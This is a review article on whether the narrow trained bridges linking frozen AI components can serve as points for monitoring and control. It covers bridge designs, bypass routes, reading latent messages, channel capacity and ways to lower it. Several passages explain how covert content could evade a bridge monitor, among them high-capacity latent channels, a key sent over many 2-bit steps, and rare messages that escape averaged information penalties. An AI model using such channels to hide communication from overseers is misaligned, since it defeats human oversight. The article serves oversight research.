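# Narrow interfaces between frozen AI components as points for monitoring and control

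## Composed systems, their bridges and the case for watching them

Many AI systems combine models that different teams trained separately for different purposes. For example, an engineer might connect a network that turns images into lists of numbers to a language model. The engineer leaves the weights of both unchanged and trains only a small module that converts the output of the first into input for the second. The result is a *composed system*. The pretrained models are its *frozen components*. Their weights stay fixed during assembly, but their behaviour can change because their inputs do. The connecting module is the *bridge*, which papers also call a connector, projector, adapter or link. In an *end-to-end model*, by contrast, all the parts train together on the final objective.

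Engineers took up composed systems mainly because they are cheap to build. People who work on AI safety are interested in them because, if everything that one component contributes to another has to pass through one small module, the bridge, that module looks like a natural place to monitor, audit, restrict or switch off the system. Whether it is depends on what the bridge computes, how much information it can carry and what else reaches the receiving component. The engineering literature goes back to 2021. Most of the direct evidence on safety dates from 2026 and comes from small open models.

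### From a picture to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which has all the parts of a composed system. It joins CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, an open language model. A user might submit a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a van and ask what is unusual about it.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces the route the photograph takes. Software crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. CLIP converts the patches into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. In the simplest version of LLaVA the bridge is a single matrix $W$, which multiplies each of these vectors:

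$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds CLIP's vectors, and $H_v$ holds the resulting visual tokens. Each visual token has the same length as a word embedding, the vector that represents one piece of text at the language model's input. The ordinary embedding table converts the user's question into word embeddings. The system places the visual tokens and these embeddings in one sequence, which Vicuna processes as it would any text, producing the answer one token at a time.

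CLIP is the *sender* and Vicuna is the *receiver*. The *message* is whatever crosses the bridge for one input, in this case the 576 visual tokens for the photograph. It is a *latent message* because it consists of continuous values instead of words, and no visual token has to match the embedding of any word in the vocabulary.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, and only the first keeps both component models frozen. In that stage they held CLIP and Vicuna fixed and trained only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. They compare this to training a "visual tokenizer" for the language model. In the second stage they kept CLIP fixed but updated $W$ and Vicuna together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and responses about images for the chatbot version. Vicuna has therefore adapted to the bridge in the finished assistant, which Liu and colleagues describe as end-to-end trained.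 A diagram of the system looks the same after either stage, so anyone who wants to rely on the parts being frozen has to check the training recipe.

### Training a bridge through a frozen receiver

Freezing a model stops its weights from changing. It does not stop gradients, the signals that tell an optimiser which way to adjust each number, from passing through the model to whatever sits in front of it. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, set out the mechanism for a system they named Frozen. An image encoder turns a picture $x$ into a short sequence of embeddings $i_1, \dots, i_n$, which stand in front of the caption's own token embeddings $t_1, t_2, \dots$. Training maximises the probability of the correct caption $y$:

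$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_l f_\theta(i_1, \dots, i_n, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})_{y_l}$$

The function $f_\theta$ is the language model with its fixed weights $\theta$, and the subscript $y_l$ picks out the score it gives to the correct next token. The optimiser differentiates this sum with respect to the image embeddings and leaves $\theta$ alone. Each embedding $i_k$ receives the gradient

$$\sum_l \nabla_{i_k} f_\theta(i_1, \dots, i_n, t_1, \dots, t_{l-1})_{y_l}$$

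which is the direction in which a small shift of $i_k$ would make the caption more probable. For a linear bridge like LLaVA's, one more application of the chain rule gives the update. If $h_k = W z_k$ is the visual token for patch $k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient that arrives at it, then the gradient for the whole matrix is $\sum_k g_k z_k^\top$. The optimiser changes $W$ by a small multiple of that and repeats with the next batch of images.

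The bridge has to find vectors to which this particular language model already responds usefully, so the receiver's fixed weights determine the format of the message. This helps an auditor somewhat, because the format will not drift while the receiver stays frozen. But the training objective measures only whether the caption is right, so a vector that no human could interpret works as well as one close to the embedding of a fitting word.

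Frozen is a partial case because only its language model is frozen. Its image encoder is trained from scratch and serves as both sender and bridge. The encoder still passes on only two embeddings per image, which worked better than one or four.

### The main kinds of bridge

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. Bridges differ mostly in the fusion mechanism.

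**Projectors** translate the sender's output without selecting from it. LLaVA's matrix is the simplest example. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with a two-layer network, $H_v = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 Z_v)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and reported better results. Both versions handle each patch separately, so 576 patches become 576 visual tokens.

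**Learned queries.** Selection is the point of the design by Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*. Their bridge, the Q-Former, is a transformer with 188 million parameters. Among those parameters are 32 query vectors, which the system learns in training and then uses unchanged for every image. The queries draw on the image features through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

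$Q$ comes from the queries, $K$ and $V$ come from the image features, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. Each query in effect computes an average over the whole image, weighted by how well each patch matches the query. The output is always 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the image's resolution. A final linear layer maps them to the language model's embedding width, and they are placed before the text in the model's input.

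Li and colleagues trained the Q-Former in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. In the first stage, which uses no large language model, the Q-Former learns to match images with their captions, to tell true pairs from false ones and to generate captions. For caption generation, they blocked the text side from attending to the image directly, so any image information a caption needs has to pass through the 32 queries. In the second stage, they attached a frozen language model and trained the Q-Former through it. They argue that a captioning objective alone, like Frozen's, is too weak to connect the two models when the language model has never been trained on images. The two-stage training also means that the form of the Q-Former's output depends partly on ordinary captions and not only on the peculiarities of one language model, which may matter to anyone who hopes to interpret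 it.

**Gated cross-attention.** Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, likewise compressed each image or video, in their case to 64 visual tokens, but those tokens never appear in the language model's input sequence. Instead the team inserted new layers between the frozen ones. A new layer lets the text positions attend to the visual tokens $x$ and adds the result to the model's running internal state $h$:

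$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, x)$$

The queries come from $h$, and the keys and values come from $x$. The gate $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer that starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered language model. The smallest Flamingo has the new layers at every level of the network, the middle one at every fourth level and the largest at every seventh. A monitor that watched only the input sequence would miss all the visual information that enters through these layers. The place to monitor that information is the 64 visual tokens, before they are passed to the various layers.

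**Hidden-state links.** The two ends of a bridge can both be language models. Developers of multi-agent systems often let one model plan and another solve, and the ordinary way to connect them is text, which the sender has to generate token by token and the receiver then has to process all over again. A link avoids that cost by passing internal values directly. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the arrangement as

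$$z_\theta(q) = f_\theta(h_s(q)), \qquad y \sim p_{\phi_r}(\cdot \mid q, z_\theta(q))$$

For a query $q$, the sender produces internal states $h_s(q)$, which the link $f_\theta$ maps to the message $z_\theta(q)$. The receiver, with frozen weights $\phi_r$, generates its response $y$ from the query and the message. Training adjusts only the link's parameters, to minimise the average of $-\log p_{\phi_r}(y \mid q, z_\theta(q))$ over queries with known correct answers. This is the captioning objective with an answer in place of the caption. Links can also form chains, for instance from a planner to a refiner to a solver, or connect several expert models to one that summarises.

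**KV-cache projectors.** A transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token at every layer, so that it need not recompute them for each new word. This store is the *KV cache*, and a system can hand it to another model. In the notation of Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, such a message is

$$m = \{(K_l, V_l)\}_{l=1}^{L}$$

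with one pair of arrays for each of the sender's $L$ layers. When the two models differ, a trained projector has to convert one cache into something that fits the other. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) does this by transforming the sender's cache and fusing it with the receiver's own. The result takes effect throughout the receiver's depth and not only at its input. Unlike the 32 vectors of BLIP-2, a KV-cache message also grows with the length of the sender's text. To read one at all, Wang and colleagues first had to cut it down: they picked four layers, averaged over groups of tokens and projected each average to 512 numbers.

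These families remain in use. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) compared several bridges between a frozen image encoder and a frozen Vicuna, all trained on the same caption data. On CIDEr, a score for agreement with human-written captions, a linear projector reached 0.29 and a two-layer projector 0.47. Bridges in the style of BLIP-2 scored 0.26 with 32 learned queries and 0.19 with 64. These low scores probably reflect the training budget as much as the design, since the comparison used one public dataset of about three million image-caption pairs, while Li and colleagues trained on 129 million images. SAVERA's own bridge scored 0.56. It takes in the user's prompt as well as the picture, so the message for a given photograph changes with the question.

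### Three senses of "narrow"

Papers call bridges small, lightweight or narrow, and these words refer to three different quantities: how many parameters the bridge has, how many numbers make up a message, and how many bits of information those numbers can convey, so a bridge can be narrow in one sense and wide in another.

| System | Trained parameters | Message for one image | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
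| Frozen | 40 million, including the image encoder | 2 embeddings | Input sequence |
| Linear projector, as in LLaVA | about 4 million | 576 visual tokens | Input sequence |
| Two-layer projector, as in LLaVA-1.5 | about 21 million | 576 visual tokens | Input sequence |
| BLIP-2 | 188 million | 32 vectors of 768 numbers | Input sequence |
| Flamingo, largest version | 10.2 billion | 64 visual tokens | Every seventh layer |

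The projector figures are based on image vectors of 1,024 numbers and the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The counts for Frozen and Flamingo come from Li and colleagues.

A linear projector has about one forty-fifth as many parameters as the Q-Former but passes on far more. Its message depends on 576 × 1,024 numbers (about 590,000), compared with 32 × 768 (about 25,000) for BLIP-2. A linear projector of this shape need not discard anything, because it maps vectors of 1,024 numbers into a space of 4,096 dimensions. Unless the matrix $W$ happens to be rank-deficient, anyone who knows it can recover the sender's output exactly. Flamingo, by contrast, has a compact message but a trained part larger than many complete language models.

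Each sense of "narrow" matters for a different safety task. A bridge with few parameters is quick to retrain, replace or compare between versions. A message with few dimensions gives a monitor less to process and makes it easier to collect enough examples. Only the number of bits limits what a sender could convey in the worst case. A message with few dimensions can still carry many bits, because each dimension holds a finely graded number. The maximum number of bits a message can carry is its *capacity*, which can be far more than the receiver uses.

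### What would have to be true

The case for treating the bridge as a control point depends on four claims. Any one of them could be false even if the other three are true, and each can be tested by experiment.

Monitoring the bridge assumes that all influence from the sender crosses it. Any other route is a *bypass*, which a monitor on the bridge cannot detect. The assumption holds by construction in LLaVA, where the picture reaches Vicuna only as visual tokens. It is harder to verify in systems of several language models, because two agents that exchange latent messages may also share a text log, a file store or a tool that the diagram of the link does not show. The direct test is to hold the message fixed, vary what the sender receives and check that the receiver's output stays the same. Even in a system that passes, the receiver's behavior can depend on inputs other than the message.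 In the formula of Huzaifa and colleagues, the receiver also gets the query $q$, so a harmful request can reach it without going through the sender.

*Someone can read the message.* Text can be read directly, but latent messages require training a second model to extract facts from the vectors and then checking its answers against something known independently. Wang and colleagues tested this with a sender that received public and private information, passed on a KV cache and also published a statement. Their reader model extracted facts from the cache and compared them with what the statement implied. In a synthetic exchange based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the comparison caught 93.1% of substituted messages with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. This shows that a reader model can check particular facts that an auditor thought to ask about, but not how much else a message holds or whether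 the receiver acts on the facts recovered.

Identical weights are weak evidence that a frozen component will keep the safety behaviour it showed in testing, such as refusing dangerous requests. There is some evidence that knowledge and skills survive, since Alayrac and colleagues found that freezing the language model protected it from losing what it had learned earlier. But tests only show how the weights respond to a range of inputs, and a bridge widens that range. A language model that accepts only text can receive one of a fixed set of embeddings at each position, 32,000 of them for the model inside Frozen. A bridge can put any vector in that position. Tests that use text prompts don't cover these additional inputs, and training the bridge involves searching among them for whatever makes the receiver produce the target answer. The assembled system therefore needs its own safety tests.

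Cutting the bridge removes a capability cleanly only if the unwanted ability disappears and the others remain. When both components are frozen, the other abilities are easy to preserve with a bridge like LLaVA's, because leaving out the visual tokens leaves the original Vicuna. LLaVA's second training stage alters Vicuna, so the same cut then leaves a model that nobody evaluated on its own. Whether the unwanted ability disappears depends on how much the receiving model can do without the bridge. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained one version of Frozen with every image blacked out, and it still answered 26.2% of the questions on a test about pictures correctly, compared with 29.5% for the version that had the images. Most of the measured ability came from the language model's ability to predict likely answers, which cutting the bridge would not have removed.

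### Where the argument comes from

The safety argument is older than most of the systems above. Ought, a research organisation that built tools for machine-assisted reasoning, proposed breaking complex reasoning into parts that are not trained jointly on a single final objective. It was responding to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that if all of a system's computation is optimised on one feedback signal, usually human ratings, a model with the right intentions gets the same feedback as one that merely behaves well during training. Ought therefore proposed building larger systems from smaller models whose function people can check one at a time. Confidence in the whole system would then rest more on understanding its parts and less on how well the whole scores.

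Composed systems with latent bridges fit this prescription only in part. As Ought wanted, their large components do not train jointly. But the bridge trains on the final objective through the frozen receiver, so the worry about a single feedback signal applies fully to it. Ought also hoped to reduce intermediate state that people cannot interpret, and a latent message is state of that kind. Sceptics of Ought's plan also object that the parts may themselves be misaligned, and that a well-built assembly of harmless parts may still pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Ought replied to the first objection that a model with limited computation and memory has less room to hide extensive knowledge.

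Another part of the case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The internal-interfaces argument, which circulated on a forum for alignment research, is that two specialised modules can cooperate only if they exchange messages in a consistent format. Anyone who works out that format can read every message in it, whereas the usual approach has to decipher a network one feature at a time. Edits at such an interface should also have fewer side effects than edits to the weights. The argument concerns interfaces that form by themselves inside end-to-end models, where the hard part is finding them. The builders of a composed system already know where the bridge is, but they still have to work out the format. The existence of a format that people could learn is a conjecture about trained networks, and the argument does not test it.

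A more demanding version comes from software engineering. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, start from a familiar complaint about machine learning, that changing anything changes everything: parts that train against one objective come to depend on each other in ways nobody recorded, so a small change forces a test of the whole. They propose "symbolic seams" between modules. A seam takes an input of a declared type and a numbered version of the current rules, and it returns an output of a declared type, a status and a record of the decision:

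$$\phi : \mathcal{T}_{in} \times \mathcal{C}^{(v)} \longrightarrow \mathcal{T}_{out} \times \text{Status} \times \text{Trace}$$

Schuler and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that drafts tickets and triggers workflows under changing approval rules. When a rule changes, the operators can update the rule set at the seam, rerun the checks there and roll the change back, all without retraining. By this standard, none of the bridges described earlier is a seam. LLaVA's matrix has no declared types beyond the length of a vector, no checks and no record. Schuler and colleagues note that interfaces between purely neural modules are often statistical and may need realignment whenever someone replaces a module. They also say that a seam makes the declared interface checkable but does not guarantee all the reasoning behind it. Their proposal is conceptual, with a worked scenario but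 no experiment.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) draws on neuroscience to make similar recommendations: specialist encoders for each kind of input, a representation space the encoders share, and outputs that people can inspect and debug one module at a time. The paper also concedes that large models trained as a unit have performed well, and it lists Flamingo among them as a success without explicit modular decomposition. That classification is odd, because Flamingo's encoder and language model were both frozen, and it shows how little agreement there is on what counts as modular.

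### The case for joint training

One objection to all this is that developers will train the parts together if that gives better results, and any boundary in the design will then fade.

There is good evidence for the first half. In *Vision-Flan* (2024), an experiment on systems built like LLaVA, tuning the bridge alone did significantly worse than tuning the bridge and the language model together. Liu and colleagues added LLaVA's second stage for the same purpose, and even Ought expected to need some end-to-end training, though less of it. But Alayrac and colleagues and Tsimpoukelli and colleagues both got lower scores when they let the language model train. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute this to image-caption pairs being far scarcer than the text on which the language model had originally trained. If that is right, the advantage of freezing shrinks as paired data becomes plentiful.

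The training mechanics suggest how the boundary between components would fade. A frozen receiver fixes the message format. Once both components are trainable, they can settle on any code that lowers the loss, and a monitor trained on last month's messages may fail on this month's. Alignment researchers who discuss systems built from predictive models have raised the more serious possibility that end-to-end training could move goals into a component meant only to predict, improving performance but making the system harder to understand. Nobody has demonstrated this in the systems described here. *Vision-Flan* does contain a milder sign that capability shifts away from the bridge. After joint tuning, the system kept more than 90% of its performance on most tasks when the tuned bridge was replaced with the one from the original pretrained LLaVA. The gains from tuning were mostly in the language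 model, where a monitor on the bridge would not find them.

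## How much information a small bridge can carry

A computer stores each number in a latent message in a fixed number of bits, and this sets a ceiling on what the message can hold. A number of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so a vector of $d$ numbers can take at most $2^{db}$, and picking out one of those conveys $db$ bits. A text token is a choice from a vocabulary of $|\mathcal{V}|$ entries, which conveys at most $\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ bits. Dividing the vector's bits by the token's bits gives a bound on $L$, the number of tokens that one vector could specify. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, write it as

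$$L \le \frac{d \cdot b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}$$

Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, takes input vectors of 2,048 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, one vector holds 32,768 bits. Specifying a token takes at most 16.97 bits, so the vector could specify about 1,931 tokens.

### A latent message next to a text message

In the two-agent system of Huzaifa and colleagues, a link carries at most 80 vectors per step from a Llama model to a Qwen model whose input width is 2,048. At 16 bits per number, the precision used in training, the ceiling is

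$$80 \times 2{,}048 \times 16 = 2{,}621{,}440 \text{ bits}$$

If the sender instead wrote a 200-token note with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the note could hold at most $200 \times 16.97 \approx 3{,}394$ bits, about 770 times less.

The comparison shows that nobody can rule out hidden content in the latent message based on its size. A 128-bit encryption key would fill eight of the message's 163,840 numbers. The same key also fits in eight text tokens, so text's lower capacity gives little protection either, although text has the advantage that people can read it.

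The comparison does not show that the link sends 2.6 million bits. The bound assumes that every pattern of bits can occur and that the receiver can tell each one from its neighbours. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, make those assumptions explicit. They give the capacity of $m$ vectors as

$$C = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that can vary usefully and $B$ is the number of values the receiver can distinguish in each. Suppose that only 100 of the 2,048 coordinates count and that the receiver can distinguish only four values in each. The 80 vectors then hold 16,000 bits, nearly five times the text note. So the latent message probably does have more room, but the factor of 770 depends on assumptions that no real receiver is likely to meet.

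Comparisons between tokens and hidden states often overlook that the raw size of a vector is not the amount of information in it. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of latent communication, compares the 15 to 17 bits of one token with the more than 40,000 raw bits in one hidden state, and treats the difference as information lost when a model writes text.

Text also carries less information per token than it could. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates that an agent's memory needed at least 110 to 281 bits on one benchmark, which 7 to 17 tokens could hold in principle. The experiment's plain-language notes used about twenty tokens for each component of what the agent had to remember.

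### Bits available, sent and used

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is the average number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $X$ be the sender's input, $Z$ the message and $\hat{Y}$ the receiver's output. If $X$ can affect $\hat{Y}$ only through a message of $n$ vectors, then

$$I(X;\hat{Y}) \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; n \cdot d \cdot b$$

The quantity on the right is the number of bits available, the middle one is the number sent, and the left one is the number used, meaning the bits that affect what the receiver does. These three quantities can differ greatly.

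If the sender and link involve no randomness, the message is a function of the sender's input and can't carry more information than that input contains. A question of 100 tokens contains at most about 1,700 bits, so a message computed from it carries at most that many, even if the bridge has room for 2.6 million. The data a sender can access may therefore matter more to an auditor than the width of its bridge, since a sender with access to private files has far more to pass on than one that reads only the question. This measure counts only information that varies with the input, so it excludes facts fixed in the sender's weights, even though those may be new to whoever reads the message.

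*Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some idea of the gap between bits available and bits used. It varied the number of vectors that agents passed to each other from 0 to 128. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.3% with no vectors, 86.8% with 80 and 86.7% with 128. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the figures were 61.4%, 64.2% and 64.4%. Going from 80 vectors to 128 raises the capacity by 60% but barely changes accuracy. Accuracy is a coarse measure, though, and a receiver could be picking up information that these questions do not test, which can be checked only by intervening on the message itself.

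### Cramming a text into one vector

Kuratov and colleagues wanted to know how much a frozen language model could get out of a single input vector if the vector were as good as possible. There is no sender and no bridge in their experiment. They placed one trainable vector $m$ in front of a text $t_1, \dots, t_N$ and used gradient descent to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid m, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

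changing nothing except $m$. Every text got its own vector and its own training run of up to 5,000 steps, which took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

They tested 50 book passages at each of several lengths to find the longest at which the model predicted more than 99% of tokens correctly. The limit was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 for Llama-3.2-3B and 512 for Llama-3.2-1B. Size alone does not explain the differences, since for Pythia-2.8B, an older model, the limit was only 128 tokens.

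A language model can guess much of a book without help, so the token counts overstate what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured *information gain*, the drop in the model's total uncertainty about the text when it has the vector:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+m}$$

Here each $H$ is a cross-entropy in bits, summed over the whole text. The gain averaged 4,866 bits for the 8B model and 2,120 for the 1B model.

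The control texts were strings of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, which a model can hardly predict. The longest recoverable string fell to 792 tokens for the 8B model and 316 for the 1B model, but the information gain hardly changed, at 4,541 and 2,265 bits. So the number of bits is roughly constant for a given model. The vector can remove about that many bits of the model's uncertainty about a text, and the text comes back intact only if its total uncertainty is below that limit. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave much the same results as the books, so memorised training data is an unlikely explanation.

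The 8B model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, so even a vector optimised for one text delivered only about 7% of the bits available. The vector is a poor way to store text because it takes up more space than the text it encodes.

Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single vector.

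The 99% threshold is lenient because Kuratov and colleagues scored each prediction with the true preceding tokens in view, a procedure called teacher forcing. A model generating freely predicts from its own earlier output, so one wrong token near the start can cause errors in everything after it. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that vectors with 99.96% accuracy under teacher forcing reproduced only 40% of the tokens on average when Llama-3.1-8B generated freely. They then built up each text one token at a time and stopped when perfect reconstruction was no longer possible. This stricter method still fit 1,438 tokens into one vector on average, and 1,697 with a change to the optimisation, so the original result mostly stands.

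Tarasov and colleagues also showed that capacity depends heavily on the receiver. They cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers, fine-tuned it briefly to repair the damage and repeated the test. With one layer it recovered 97 tokens, with four layers 400, and with all 32 layers 1,438. Capacity also depends on how the receiver produces text. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), frozen models had to produce the whole text in a single pass instead of token by token. They produced only one token from one trained vector, but hundreds from two.

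Crammed vectors can impair the model that receives them. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% normally and 40.8% with a crammed vector in front, even though the original passage was still in the input. On a test that required written answers, the model stopped producing valid answers, while a random vector did little harm. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vectors steer the model by brittle means and do not give it information it can use flexibly. If that holds generally, a crammed vector would be poorly suited to carrying a covert message, because the receiver would visibly malfunction.

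### What a trained encoder can do

In a composed system, the bridge has to produce each message in one pass, for inputs it has never seen, without 20 minutes of optimisation per message. Kuratov and colleagues report that the best learned encoders losslessly compress about ten tokens into each vector, about two orders of magnitude fewer than their own optimised vectors held.

*CoRoVA* (2025), a project on code completion, describes a failed attempt to close that gap by training a bridge to imitate crammed vectors. Identical texts had crammed vectors that lay far apart, and a slight change to a vector often made it decode to completely different text. The network could memorise a small set of examples but learned nothing general. Tarasov and colleagues found a similar limit with SmolLM2-1.7B. They trained a shared matrix for 50 texts, so that each text needed only 256 numbers of its own, and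 recovered 742 tokens per text. When they kept the matrix fixed and used 50 new texts, they recovered 8.7 tokens per text.

Encoders trained directly to reproduce text have done better. Liu and Qiu (2025), in *Context Cascade Compression*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to compress documents for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model reproduced documents of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens with 98.4% precision from 64 vectors and 93.3% from 32. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, aimed for exact copies. They split one small model into an encoder half and a decoder half, with 256 vectors between them. Their better version reproduced 97.4% of news articles of up to 1,024 tokens word for word.

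Reconstruction gets much worse at higher compression ratios. *When Less is More* (2026) trained compressors of many sizes at 4, 16 and 64 tokens per vector and scored the reconstructions with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.90 to 0.97 at 4 tokens per vector and from 0.17 to 0.33 at 64. For source code, *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) reports scores equivalent to 0.84 at 4 tokens per vector, 0.67 at 8 and 0.17 at 128.

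| Source | Tokens per vector | Fidelity | What the researchers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuratov and colleagues | 1,568 | Over 99% of tokens, teacher-forced | One vector per text |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 1,438 | 100% of tokens, free generation | One vector per text |
| Pathak and colleagues | Up to 4 | 97.4% of documents exact | Encoder and decoder |
| Liu and Qiu | About 20 | 98.4% precision | Encoder and decoder |
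| Liu and Qiu | About 40 | 93.3% precision | Encoder and decoder |

The rows use different fidelity measures, so they are only roughly comparable. If near-perfect copies count, the gap has narrowed a little since Kuratov and colleagues described it. But the improvement comes from systems in which the decoder was trained to read the messages, which is not possible with a frozen receiver. Pathak and colleagues also tested ICAE, an earlier compressor whose decoder stays frozen. With 256 vectors, it exactly reproduced 13.4% of the same news articles.

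Even these modest rates matter for monitoring. 80 vectors could carry about 240 words at four tokens per vector, and about 1,200 words at twenty.

Reconstruction scores can also overstate how much of a text the message contains, because a decoder fills gaps with what it learned in training. *When Less is More* tested this with texts that contradict common knowledge, such as a passage stating that Einstein was born in France. At four tokens per vector, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor had the highest BLEU score in its family, 0.97, but accuracy on questions about the altered facts was only 74%, compared with 84% for the 4-billion-parameter version. An auditor who reconstructs a fluent text from a message should therefore not assume that every statement in it came from the sender.

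Most bridges do not need to carry text verbatim. The compressor in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* turns web-search results into a few vectors for a frozen agent, and is trained with a reward for leaving the agent's next action unchanged. It cut the agent's token use by 70% to 89%, and answers became more accurate, so the agent evidently did not need most of what the search results contained for the task.

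### Lowering the ceiling

An engineer can reduce the information a bridge carries by sending fewer numbers through it, rounding them, adding noise to them, or training the bridge with a penalty on how much information it sends.

Sending fewer numbers proportionally reduces the maximum information a bridge can carry, but it takes far fewer numbers to bring that maximum into the range of text. BLIP-2 sends 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, which is compact for an image bridge but can still carry up to about 393,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

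Rounding restricts each number in a message to one of $k$ values, so a message of $D$ numbers holds at most $D \log_2 k$ bits. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) uses this bound to analyse networks with low-precision arithmetic. Rounding every number in the 80-vector message to one of two values lowers its limit to 163,840 bits, which is a sixteenth of the original limit but still 48 times that of the 200-token note. Codes drawn from a small fixed list are a more extreme form of rounding.

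Noise works by making nearby values indistinguishable. If each of $D$ numbers has average power (mean squared value) $P$, and the system adds independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each, the capacity is at most

$$\frac{D}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right) \text{ bits}$$

*GRIP* (2026) describes a reasoning system with a deliberately small channel of this kind. Each piece of verified evidence passes to the decoder as four noisy numbers, with both $P$ and $\sigma^2$ about 1. The formula then gives 2 bits, and the paper puts the limit at 2 to 4 bits per step. Without the noise, four 16-bit numbers could carry 64 bits. The limit covers only this path, since the decoder also receives the question and the earlier reasoning steps at full width. It also applies to each step separately, so a sender could transmit a 128-bit key in 64 steps at 2 bits per step.

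The noise limit holds only if $P$ is fixed. A sender that can scale up its values can make the noise negligible, so something outside the sender's control has to normalise the message before the noise is added. Noise alone is impractical for wide messages. To bring the 80-vector message down to the ceiling of the 200-token note, the noise would need about 34 times the power of the signal.

The fourth method, the *information bottleneck*, leaves the width of the message alone and changes the training objective. Tishby and colleagues introduced it in 2000. In the form given in *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), training looks for an encoder $p(z \mid x)$ that minimises

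$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

$X$ is again the sender's input and $Z$ the message, and $Y$ is what the receiver has to predict, such as the answer to a question. The first term penalizes the encoder for every bit it sends about the input. The second rewards it for bits that help predict $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this reward relative to the penalty. With a small $\beta$, the encoder sends almost nothing. As $\beta$ grows, it sends more, until the message contains everything in $X$ that helps predict $Y$ and further bits would not improve accuracy.

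*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that in an ordinary network, which has no randomness and uses common activation functions, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for continuous inputs. For inputs from a finite list and almost all settings of the weights, it is a constant that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. This is because the layers lose no information in exact arithmetic, even if the information becomes hard to extract. The penalty on $I(X;Z)$ is therefore meaningful only with noise or rounding. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds noise to the network, and *Information Bottleneck* uses networks whose precision is low enough to count the states exactly.

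If engineers remove the noise after training, the numbers can again hold as many bits as their precision allows, which defeats the purpose of using noise for control. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) observes that adding noise in actual use is typically unnecessary, because noise gives the receiver no information about the task. That is sensible when the goal is accuracy.

A penalty on mutual information is also weaker than a cap, because mutual information is an average over inputs. An encoder that sends 1,000 bits on one input in a thousand and nothing on the others averages only about one bit per message. Training would hardly penalise this encoder, but its rare message could contain a whole paragraph. A cap on the count and precision of the numbers applies to every message, including the rare ones that a safety monitor is meant to catch.

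## Information leakage through labelled bottlenecks

Limiting the size of a message does not control what it is about. Engineers can try to control that by giving each number in the message a name, such as "has black wings", and training the number to match it. Researchers call this a *concept bottleneck model*. They have studied such models closely since 2020 and have found that the numbers often carry information beyond what their names describe, which is called *leakage*.

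Nearly all of this research concerns image classifiers, many of which identify birds, and very little concerns large models. But the datasets usually record the true value of every named concept, so researchers can check what information a number carries beyond the concept it is named after, which they can rarely do for a latent message.

### From photograph to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The *concept encoder* $g$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns one score for each of $k$ named concepts. The *label predictor* $f$ takes only those scores and returns the final answer:

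$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

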